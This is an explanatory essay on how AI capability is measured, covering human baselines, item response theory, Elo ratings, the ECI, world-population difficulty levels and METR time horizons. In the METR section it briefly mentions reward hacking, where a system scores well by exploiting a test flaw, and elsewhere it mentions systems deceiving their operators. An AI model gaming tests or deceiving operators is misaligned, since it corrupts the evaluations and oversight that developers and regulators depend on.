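# Human reference points and absolute scales in measuring AI capability

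## What a capability scale is and where its numbers come from

A capability scale assigns numbers to AI systems according to what they can do. Researchers use the numbers to compare systems and track progress, and developers and governments use them to judge when a system needs stronger safeguards. Most of the numbers begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks called items. Testers try to estimate a system's ability from the items it solves. They can't measure ability directly, as they could measure length with a ruler, so whoever builds a scale has to choose something to measure it against, and researchers disagree about what that should be.

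OpenAI's language model o1, released in December 2024, could be described as scoring above the average expert on a science examination. It can also be compared with other models. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, puts o1 at about 143 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score computed from many benchmarks. That is some 13 points above Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A third way to describe o1, without reference to experts or other models, is by its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Lower is better, and o1's loss is about 0.904, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

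People fix the number in the first description. Had the testers recruited stronger experts, o1 would have come out lower against them without changing at all. A scale whose unit or fixed points come from human performance is a human-referenced scale. On the ECI, other AI systems do this work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, and every other model's number expresses its position relative to those two, which makes the index a model-referenced scale. Loss needs only a body of text and a formula. A model that predicted every next fragment with certainty would have a loss of zero even if no person or other model had ever tried. A scale of this sort, with its zero and unit fixed by the task or by mathematics, is here an absolute scale. (Absolute does not mean universal. Change the text and the loss changes.)

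These descriptions can give different results for the same pair of systems. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, has the same loss as o1, about 0.904, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's internal capability index (142.5 against 127), as The Rupture Brief reports. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the results differ because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The difference matters because Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes loss as a shared measure on which developers could base safety standards.

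### Comparing test-takers or describing a skill

Educational testing went through a version of this argument sixty years ago. According to James Popham's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014), the psychologist Robert Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews during the Second World War and compared each trainee's score with those of earlier trainees, the norm group. A trainee at the 98th percentile had done better than nearly all of them. This worked well for filling a limited number of places, because the aim was to pick the best trainees.

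After the war Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which pupils worked through material in small steps and designers revised the material until nearly everybody learned it. It worked so well that almost every pupil scored close to perfect on tests, and ranking them no longer gave useful information. Testers call this loss of information a ceiling effect. In 1963 Glaser proposed comparing each score with a clearly described skill or body of knowledge instead of with other pupils' scores. He called this criterion-referenced measurement, in contrast to the older norm-referenced kind.

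Popham's example is a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. A criterion-referenced reading of a pupil's result is that the pupil can spell 90 percent of the list. A norm-referenced reading might put the same pupil at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how well the norm group spelled. ASCD's article stresses that these are two ways to read a score, not two kinds of test. A school district can write a test to check mastery of three mathematical skills, use it for some years, and then publish percentile tables for it without changing a question.

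AI benchmarks work the same way. "Solves 78 percent of the items" is criterion-referenced if someone has described well what the items cover. "Scores above the experts" is norm-referenced, with the experts as the norm group. AI researchers call the measured score of a stated group of people on the same test a human baseline. "Scores above every earlier model" is also norm-referenced. Critics who want to compare AI systems with other AI systems instead of people are proposing a new norm group, which is a smaller change than giving up norm groups.

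A scale that doesn't use people as a reference point still needs someone to define the skill, neither too narrowly nor too broadly. Popham recalls American schools that were overwhelmed by hundreds of narrow objectives, and then a testing consortium whose stated aim for reading was so broad that teachers could not have told what it covered. A benchmark that claims to cover "reasoning" is also too broad. The choice of items still depends on people too, because the words on Popham's list are hard for pupils, and a different sort of speller might find other words hard.

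### Which statements the numbers support

However a scale's numbers are assigned, we also need to know how much arithmetic we can meaningfully do with them. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) introduced the usual vocabulary for this. A British committee had spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure human sensation, and had disagreed mainly about the meaning of "measurement". Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, suggested asking what rule assigns the numbers, and then how one could change all of them without making the scale unfit for its purpose. The numbers carry more information when fewer such changes are possible.

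An ordinal scale records only order, so its numbers can be replaced by any others that keep the same order. If we know only which of three days was coldest and which was hottest, 1, 2, 3 and 1, 10, 500 are equally good labels. An interval scale also records the relative size of differences, so its numbers can be changed only by multiplying them by a positive constant and adding another constant. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does this (multiply by 1.8, add 32). The rises from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. Ratios are not preserved, since 20 is twice 10 but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale has a true zero, so its numbers can only be multiplied by a positive constant, which preserves ratios. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the same two temperatures are about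 293 and 283. The higher one is therefore about 3.5 percent greater, and it is double the lower one in Celsius only because of where that scale places its zero.

| Scale | Permitted change to all the numbers | Temperature example | Statement about AI that it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Days ranked from coldest to hottest | "A is better than B" |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Celsius | "The best system improved as much this year as last year" |
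| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Kelvin | "A is twice as capable as B" |

Each row also supports the statements in the rows above it. (Stevens had a fourth type, the nominal scale, in which numbers are mere labels, as on football shirts.)

Even the top row assumes that systems can be ordered by capability. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes measurement as a mapping from a relation among systems, such as "is at least as capable as", onto the ordering of numbers. The mapping exists only if the relation behaves like an ordering. If A beats B on most tasks, B beats C on most tasks and C beats A on most tasks, no assignment of numbers can represent those results.

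The percentage of items solved is a ratio scale for counting items, since 80 solved items are twice 40, but it is a much weaker scale for measuring ability. Suppose system A solves 80 of 100 items and system B solves 40. If we replace twenty easy items that both solve with twenty hard ones that neither can, A solves 60 and B solves 20. A's score has gone from twice B's to three times B's, though neither system changed. A later table by Stevens, reprinted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, accordingly classifies raw scores as ordinal, along with the hardness of minerals.

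Claims about the speed of progress require an interval scale, because they compare differences between scores. For example, Epoch AI finds that since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without such reasoning. This comparison does not require a ratio scale, because the ratio of two differences is the same for any choice of zero and unit. Epoch AI's *FAQ* claims roughly an interval scale for the ECI and nothing stronger. It says that a single ECI value has no meaning alone, but that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. One therefore cannot conclude that GPT-5, at 150, is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130.

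Stevens did not expect researchers to follow his scheme strictly. He thought most psychological scales, including intelligence tests, were ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones, and he conceded that averaging such scores, though strictly improper, often gave useful results. Statisticians have disputed the scheme ever since. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that its use in statistical software ignores the original criticisms and decades of newer work in data analysis. The scheme is more defensible as a way to check whether a claim about AI progress would still hold if the scale's zero or unit changed.

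### From solved items to an ability

If raw percentages vary with the choice of items, one remedy is to estimate how hard each item is and adjust for it. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that nearly all AI evaluations instead simply average the results over the items. This amounts to adopting classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, places each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty on one scale.

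The simplest model in the family comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. According to Briggs in *The Rasch Model Paradigm*, Rasch developed it because he wanted to know how much weak readers had gained from special reading classes. The pupils had taken different tests before and after the classes, so a score of 60 percent on an easy text followed by 55 percent on a harder one could mean progress or decline.

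Rasch's solution starts from odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Give each person a positive number for strength and each item a positive number for hardness, and let the odds of success be strength divided by hardness. Someone whose strength is three times an item's hardness will then succeed three times for every failure. A probability is odds divided by one plus odds, so

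P = strength / (strength + hardness).

Differences are easier to handle than ratios, and logarithms turn one into the other. Let ability be the natural logarithm of strength, and difficulty the natural logarithm of hardness. The logarithm of the odds is then ability minus difficulty, the odds themselves are exp(ability − difficulty), and the probability becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

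When ability equals difficulty, the exponential is 1 and the chance of success is one half. The theory accordingly defines an item's difficulty as the ability at which a test-taker succeeds half the time. Ability and difficulty are measured in logits. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1 logit, the odds of success are 2.72 to 1, or 73 percent. The chance rises to 88 percent with a gap of 2 logits and 95 percent with a gap of 3. If difficulty exceeds ability by 1 logit, the chance is 27 percent.

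Rasch favored this formula because it lets one compare two people without mentioning the item. Suppose system A has ability 2 and system B has ability 1. On an item of difficulty 0 they succeed 88 and 73 percent of the time, and on an item of difficulty 1 they succeed 73 and 50 percent of the time. The gap grows from 15 percentage points to 23, but A's odds of success are 2.72 times B's on both items, because the item's difficulty cancels when B's log-odds are subtracted from A's. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, proved that one can also estimate the items' difficulties without knowing the people's abilities, using only how many answers each person got right, and estimate the people's abilities without knowing the items' difficulties. Briggs takes the cancellation as grounds for treating the logit scale as an interval scale, provided the data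 fit the model, though critics answer that even this spacing is a convention.

The model may not fit the data. Rasch tested a related model of reading aloud by grouping children by their total number of misreadings, and found that the average number of errors in each text rose in proportion to that total, as the model predicted. AI systems may well fail checks of this kind, because the theory treats mistakes as random once ability and difficulty are known. Jo and Wilson list evidence that a language model's mistakes depend systematically on the wording of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. A system that solves an item in one phrasing and fails it in another hardly has a single probability of success on that item.

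### Why the scale needs an anchor

Rasch's formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty. If 10 is added to every ability and every difficulty, a system at 2 facing an item at 1 becomes a system at 12 facing an item at 11, but the gap is still 1 and the chance of success is still 73 percent. The same holds for every other pair, so no test result could distinguish the two versions, and the scale's zero is arbitrary. According to *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model* (2009), such a shift is the only way to change the numbers in Rasch's model without changing its predictions. In models that also give each item a slope (how sharply success rises with ability), the unit is arbitrary too, because multiplying all abilities and difficulties by a constant and dividing the slopes by it leaves the predictions unchanged.

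Someone therefore has to fix a value arbitrarily. An anchor is a test-taker or item given a fixed value so that the other values on the scale have meaning. Rasch suggested choosing one test as the reference. Testers in the Rasch tradition usually set the average item difficulty to zero, while another tradition sets people's average ability to zero and the standard deviation of their abilities to one. *Standard Errors*, a note on the Rasch model, compares the zero to that of a temperature scale set at the freezing point of water. The ECI's formula includes slopes, which leaves both the zero and the unit open. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fix them, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius.

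So part of the dispute over human and model reference points is about labels. If a group of experts and several AI systems have all taken the same benchmark, an analyst who fits Rasch's model to the results can set the zero at the experts' average or at a chosen AI system, and the predictions about who solves which items will be identical. But the choice of items and test-takers affects the estimates themselves, and relabelling the scale can't undo that effect.

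Anchoring errors can also go unnoticed. dexterities' *Comparing parameter estimates from dexter* (2018), a guide to a software package for analysing tests, calls the arbitrary origin "easily overlooked" and gives the example of an investigator who tests 15-year-olds in two successive years and analyses each year separately. If the second year's items are one logit harder on average and each analysis sets its own average difficulty to zero, the second group will seem to have lost a logit of ability even if the two groups are equally able. Including some of the same items in both years makes it possible to correct this. If a shared item has a difficulty of 0.5 in the first analysis and −0.5 in the second, the second scale is one logit too low, and adding 1 to all its values aligns the two. AI benchmarks go out of date quickly, so any index that spans several years depends on a similar overlap,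 with enough models taking both the old tests and the new.

Anchoring a scale does not help when the test items no longer distinguish between systems. Systems 5 and 7 logits above every item on a hundred-item test will each miss fewer than one item on average. The formula gives no finite estimate for a perfect score, because any higher ability would fit the result slightly better. For this reason, Epoch AI includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10 and 90 percent of the possible range.

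### Ratings from contests

One can drop the items and let the test-takers face each other. Chess has done so for decades with the system of the physicist Arpad Elo, in which each player has a rating, a number estimated from wins and losses that predicts the result of the next contest. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score (a win counts 1 and a draw one half) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

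Since 10 is e raised to the power 2.303, the same formula can be written as E = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)/174)). This is Rasch's formula with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty, and with 174 rating points to one logit. A lead of 174 points therefore gives an expected score of 73 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent. After each game, the ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a typical multiplier of 20, a player with an expected score of 0.73 gains about 5 points for winning and loses about 15 for losing.

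The formula leaves the zero point arbitrary, so adding 1,000 to every chess rating in the world would not change any prediction. The scale also has no maximum, a property that Epoch AI notes the ECI shares with Elo ratings. A rating of 2,000 earned among club players cannot be compared with a 2,000 earned among computer programs unless some competitors have played in both pools, just as two tests need items in common.

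### The question and the main positions

Researchers disagree about which reference should support claims about AI progress, and how strong those claims can be. Some think people should remain the reference. They report human baselines or measure a system's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate. Others would compare AI systems with one another, using Elo ratings or indices like the ECI. A third group looks for scales that do not depend on who takes the test, based either on how well a model predicts text or on the properties that make tasks hard. Still others think that no single scale is enough and that the right one depends on the claim.

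They differ on whether beating a champion or matching an expert shows the competence it seems to show, whether a ten-point gain represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale, and what the numbers can mean once no human can solve the items. The answers matter most for capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards, because a threshold is a point on a scale and has to keep its meaning as systems improve.

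## The case for measuring AI against people

The argument for measuring AI against people starts from the decisions that capability measurements have to inform. An employer considering giving a task to an AI system wants to know whether it would do the work as well as the current staff. A regulator deciding whether to approve a self-driving car wants to know whether it would crash less often than a human driver. Comparisons with other AI systems answer neither question, because the alternative in both cases is a person. It also matters which person. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, would compare the car with a driver who has modern safety technology, since that is the driver it would replace.

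People also know roughly what other people can do. An official who hears that a system drafts contracts as well as an experienced lawyer can picture some of the consequences, but could not do so from an ECI of 150. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, make this point about policymakers and the public. They add that a population of AI models is a volatile reference because the models improve quickly, whereas human abilities change little from year to year. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, want to measure artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth and depth of human thinking. They use humans as the reference because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence.

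Other units began the same way. James Watt rated steam engines in horsepower, and engineers kept the unit long after engines became more powerful than any horse. The metre started as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. Romero and colleagues conclude that a scale can take its unit from something familiar and then measure things quite unlike it. They give the same answer to the objection that measuring people on a scale built from people is circular. One could define a foot as the average length of human feet, then use it to measure both individual feet and tables.

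The most recent argument is about control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They believe that even perfectly aligned AI, which would do what its makers intended, might be dangerous, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). If this reasoning is right, the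 limit should be on how far AI's capabilities exceed people's, and stating it requires a scale that includes people.

Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, or who would check that developers respect it. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because the proposal would make developers prove their safeguards, but the human level used to set the limits can certainly change. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman says the limits can rise as human capabilities grow. If people count as more capable when they work with AI tools, every better tool would raise the limit for the next one. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the yardstick, but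 perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss, so it has no built-in human reference point. Someone would still have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which distance above people.

### Which people, and at what

Measuring AI against people requires choosing which people. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they compare a system's English writing only with that of literate people fluent in English. Their framework has a level 0 for technology without AI and five levels above it.

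| Level | What the system must do | Share of skilled adults still ahead | Example in a narrow field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal or slightly beat an unskilled person | Not stated | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | Reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults | One half | Siri, Alexa |
| 3, Expert | Reach the 90th percentile | One tenth | Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | Reach the 99th percentile | One hundredth | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
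| 5, Superhuman | Outperform all humans | None | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

A general system reaches a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. So in September 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at level 1, although it already wrote short essays and simple code at level 2. They decline to say how many tasks count as "most", and they describe what a benchmark for the levels should be like but don't provide one. They also expect job displacement at the Expert level, and they place most worries about extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators, at the two highest levels.

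The top level, level 5, has no upper limit. The chess program Stockfish is at level 5, and a program that beat it in every game would be too.

Three of the same researchers helped to write a successor, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a different reference group, a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. People and AI systems would take the same tests, with the same instructions and tools, in ten faculties that include perception, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. The result for each faculty is the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The choice of reference group can change this percentage a lot. Most adults can't program, so a mediocre coding system might outperform 90 percent of a representative sample and still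 do worse than half of all programmers. Burnell and colleagues have published a protocol and invented example profiles but no results, and they say good tests are scarce for several of the faculties, including metacognition and learning.

Hendrycks and colleagues measure AI against a well-educated adult. They adapt the tests that psychologists give to people, following Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities based on a century of test results. Ten abilities count for 10 percent each, and a total of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 earned all 10 points for mathematics and all 10 for reading and writing, but only 4 for working memory and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information.

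In Glaser's terms this is a criterion-referenced score, and the well-educated adult determines which abilities it covers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions of AGI, says the scheme specifies its reference group precisely. It finds the definition ambiguous only about whether performing well when prompted is enough. Burnell and colleagues, however, count the scheme among existing efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance.

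Researchers also disagree about how to combine the ten scores into a total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that people with an extreme deficiency in one ability usually can't function well, however strong their other abilities. On that view, GPT-5's missing memory should lower its total by much more than 10 points. GPT-5 would score zero if the ten scores were multiplied and the tenth root taken (the geometric mean) instead of added. Which total is better depends on the use. An employer who needs a report checked can ignore the missing memory, but it would matter a great deal in a colleague who has to learn the job.

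OpenAI's *GDPval* is closer to the employer's question. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built it to get early evidence of AI's economic effects, since adoption rates and growth figures lag behind them. They recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, who supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with the human expert's, without being told which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they rated the model's work at least as good, so 50 percent is roughly parity.

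Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original results, with 47.6 percent. Arora (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9 percent on *GDPval* by December 2025. The graders agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, so any single verdict is unreliable, although each model's score averages nine comparisons for each of the 220 tasks. Averaging would not remove a bias that the graders shared, and Patwardhan and colleagues concede that graders may sometimes have recognized a model by its style. They also concede that their instructions contain everything the worker needs to know, whereas in a real job workers often have to find out what the client wants. In a further experiment, the models did worse when the instructions left out context.

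The result also depends on which work a benchmark samples. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because frontier models will have most of their effect in a few valuable fields. Their own benchmark covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. When they released it in November 2026, the best model scored 12 percent, as Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx*. This percentage and GDPval's 70.9 percent measure different things, so the difference between them is not meaningful. But reading 70.9 percent as "better than professionals" is justified only for the tasks in GDPval.

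### How good the baselines are

All of these schemes need good data about people, and AI researchers often have poor data. Romero and colleagues cite a review by Wei and colleagues (2025), *Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency*, which found small samples, samples recruited for convenience, people and models who had taken different sets of items, and results without any statement of uncertainty. (Kevin Wei, who led the review, is also one of Romero's co-authors.)

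A small sample gives only a rough estimate of human performance. Suppose ten experts average 70 percent on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the average is 15 divided by the square root of 10, or 4.7 points, so the true average for experts of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 80 percent. A model that scores 76 percent may or may not be better than the average expert. Recruiting more people would narrow the range, but the sample would still not represent experts in general if all of them were graduate students from the same department.

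Testing conditions also complicate comparisons with people. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation credits the model with effectively human-level performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The model beat the foundation's baseline for how efficiently people play on 96 percent of the levels. But Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that it scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard set-up and 99.9 percent with an OpenAI-specific adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between calls. One can defend the adapter, since human players also remember what they were just thinking, but a reader who sees only the words "human-level" can't tell that there was a choice of set-up.

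Better reporting would fix part of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. Even a careful baseline applies to only one test. When models solve nearly all of its items and researchers move to a harder test, they have to recruit and test people again.

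### A scale based on everyone

Romero and colleagues accept these criticisms and offer the most developed reply. They want to attach the human reference to the difficulty of items instead of to a particular test, and to use the whole world population as the reference group. The level of an item is

level = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world population that would solve it under exam conditions, and B is the base, the factor by which that share falls with each level.

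With a base of 10, an item that everyone solves is at level 0, and an item that one person in ten solves is at level 1. An item that 1 percent solve is at level 2, because 1 percent is 10 to the power −2. An item that only one person in 8 billion solves is at about level 9.9, the base-10 logarithm of 8 billion. The choice of base only sets the size of the unit. With a base of 2, the items at levels 2 and 9.9 would be at levels 6.6 and 32.9, and the second would still be 4.95 times the first. Romero and colleagues therefore call this a ratio scale, with its zero at universal success. The ratios describe how rare success is among people, so a system at level 4 isn't necessarily twice as capable as one at level 2.

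The world population includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this makes "human-level" easier for AI to reach than a comparison with healthy, educated adults would. But they say the population only sets the scale, and researchers can then place any group on it, such as 15-year-olds at school or practising lawyers.

Nobody has tested the world population, so they start from five public sets of results:

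- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, from which they use 64 items
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for pupils aged about 10 and 14
- ICAR, a free reasoning test whose main sample of nearly 97,000 people consists mostly of students, about three quarters of them in the United States
- a two-minute reasoning test of 168,415 British adults from the UK Biobank health study
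- ReliabilityBench, with 401 items and 189 participants in Britain and the United States

The researchers then use language models to estimate how everyone else would have done. In one PISA item, pupils are given a formula that relates a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace, and must calculate his walking speed. In the sample, 19 percent solved it. The researchers give a language model the item, this percentage and a description of the pupils, and ask what share of all people alive in 2025 would succeed, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health. If the model answered 10 percent, the item would move from level 0.72 among the pupils to level 1. The researchers put such questions to five language models in 27 wordings.

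To check the method, the researchers gave the models results from one subgroup, such as younger participants or a single country, and asked them to estimate the success rate of the full sample, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, the models' average error was 0.03 to 0.04, or 3 to 4 percentage points. Assuming that the full sample did as well as the subgroup gave an error of 0.068, so the models added information. On TIMSS, the models' errors were 0.12 to 0.16, and the same assumption gave 0.129. Two of the five models did slightly better than that and three did worse. All five also ranked the items by difficulty less accurately than the raw subgroup results did.

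On TIMSS, the estimates had a correlation of about 0.59 with the real results for a group of mainly Western and English-speaking countries, but only about 0.02, no better than guessing, for a second group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. This pattern is a serious defect in a scale meant to represent the whole world, since most people live outside the countries where the method works, though Romero and colleagues treat it as a useful measure of cultural distance. The check also only tests extrapolation from part of a sample to the whole sample. Extrapolating to 8 billion people is a much larger step, and there are no true figures to compare the result with.

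Small errors in estimating how many people can solve an item also matter more when the item is difficult. If 50 percent of people can solve an item and the estimate is 53 percent, the item's level changes from 0.30 to 0.28. If 1 percent can solve it and the estimate is 4 percent, its level drops from 2 to 1.4. Estimates accurate to within 3 percentage points are therefore good enough for ordinary school questions, but of little use for items that one person in a thousand can solve. The comparison with advanced AI requires items at least that hard.

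### Different bases for different abilities

The scale is also meant to make different abilities comparable. Romero and colleagues build on ADeLe, a framework in which language models rate each item from 0 to 5 or more on 18 kinds of demand. ADeLe's rule of thumb was that each step up in the rating makes success ten times rarer. To test this, the researchers took the items for which a given demand was the highest, averaged their estimated levels at each rating, and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 would confirm the factor of 10. For volume, which reflects how long a competent person needs for the item, the slope was 1.5, so each step makes success about 32 times rarer (10 to the power 1.5).

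| Kind of demand | Fitted base | How much rarer success becomes from rating 1 to rating 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | About 1,000,000 times |
| Attention and scanning | 17 | About 87,000 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | About 2,000 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 670 times |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | About 7 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | About 2.5 times |

If these figures are roughly right, a system that handles items rated 5 for comprehension outperforms far fewer people than one that handles items rated 5 for volume, so comparing abilities by their ratings would give a badly distorted profile. After correcting for this, Romero and colleagues find that current AI systems rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in the other abilities.

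The exact bases are less reliable. Each line rests on at most five averages, and the data include few hard items. For social cognition the line slopes downwards, as if people found the harder items easier, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of examples. Some of the bases may also be low because all the ICAR and UK Biobank items are multiple-choice. If an item has four options and people who don't know the answer guess, about a quarter of them will be right, so the item can't rise much above level 0.6 however hard it is. Comprehension might have a higher base on tests where people write their answers.

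### What a higher level could mean

The highest level that living people can define is 9.9, for an item that only one person on Earth can solve. An item that two people can solve is at level 9.6. If nobody can solve it, p is zero and the formula gives infinity. Until 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about prime numbers, was one of these unsolved items. Landymore mentions that AI has since produced a solution, but the scale can't measure how far beyond people that puts the system. Every problem that no human has solved gets the same infinite level, including ones that might have taken a mathematician another month.

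One could extend the scale by imagining a larger population. Only one person in a trillion could solve an item at level 12, so we would expect to search 125 planets as populous as Earth to find a solver. Adding everyone who has ever lived, about 100 billion people, extends the scale only to about 11. Beyond that, one has to assume how quickly people become rarer at the highest levels of ability, and we cannot check that assumption with test results.

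Horsepower can measure engines stronger than a horse because engineers can calculate an engine's power from force and speed, without comparing it to a horse. Power also adds up, so ten horses pulling together supply ten horsepower. Defenders of the human reference can argue that people are likewise needed only to define the unit, as horses were for Watt, but nothing similar is known for ability. A thousand people who can each solve level 2 items may do no better on a level 5 item than the best of them would alone. The scale therefore needs a separate rule for what makes one superhuman task harder than another, and the ratings that Romero and colleagues use stop at "5 or more".

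Other researchers change the reference at this point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of what might follow human-level AI, defines further progress as a rise in an agent's Legg-Hutter score, its expected performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle carry out. This definition of progress doesn't depend on a comparison with people, but the study calls the score hypothetical. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest a more practical approach for GDPval, replacing the human experts with increasingly strong models as the baseline. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI systems, already uses GDPval's tasks to compare models with one another. It reports, for instance, that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

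Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds people, and either change would leave them without a way to measure that. The schemes based on ranking people can show that a system has passed everyone, but not by how much. A human unit that doesn't depend on rank might do better. Working time is one candidate, because a task can take a skilled person a day, a month or ten years, and the number is meaningful as long as someone could finish the work.

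## Human working time as a unit of difficulty

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produces the best-known scale based on human working time, called the time horizon. GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes, which means that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. Although the scale uses human working time as its unit, it has no percentiles and no particular horizon that counts as "human-level", so it doesn't end where human performance does.

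A two-hour horizon means that the tasks take people two hours, not that a system can work alone for that long. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### How METR computes a horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Typically about four people attempt each task (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the length is two hours, which is twice the shorter time and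 half the longer.

Each AI system then makes six attempts at every task, using software that lets it run commands and write files. A program scores the attempts, and METR's staff review suspicious successes for reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. METR uses base-2 logarithms, so going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from eight hours to sixteen. The curve is

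P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × log₂(horizon / task time))).

Here the horizon is the task time at which the chance of success is 50 percent, and the slope is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task time doubles.

Suppose a system has a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the chance of success is about 77 percent. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance is about 23 percent. An 80 percent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80 percent horizon is 4 hours halved 2.31 times, or about 48 minutes.

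The horizon therefore depends heavily on the chosen success rate. For the same system, a 99 percent horizon would be about 70 seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at 99 percent, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

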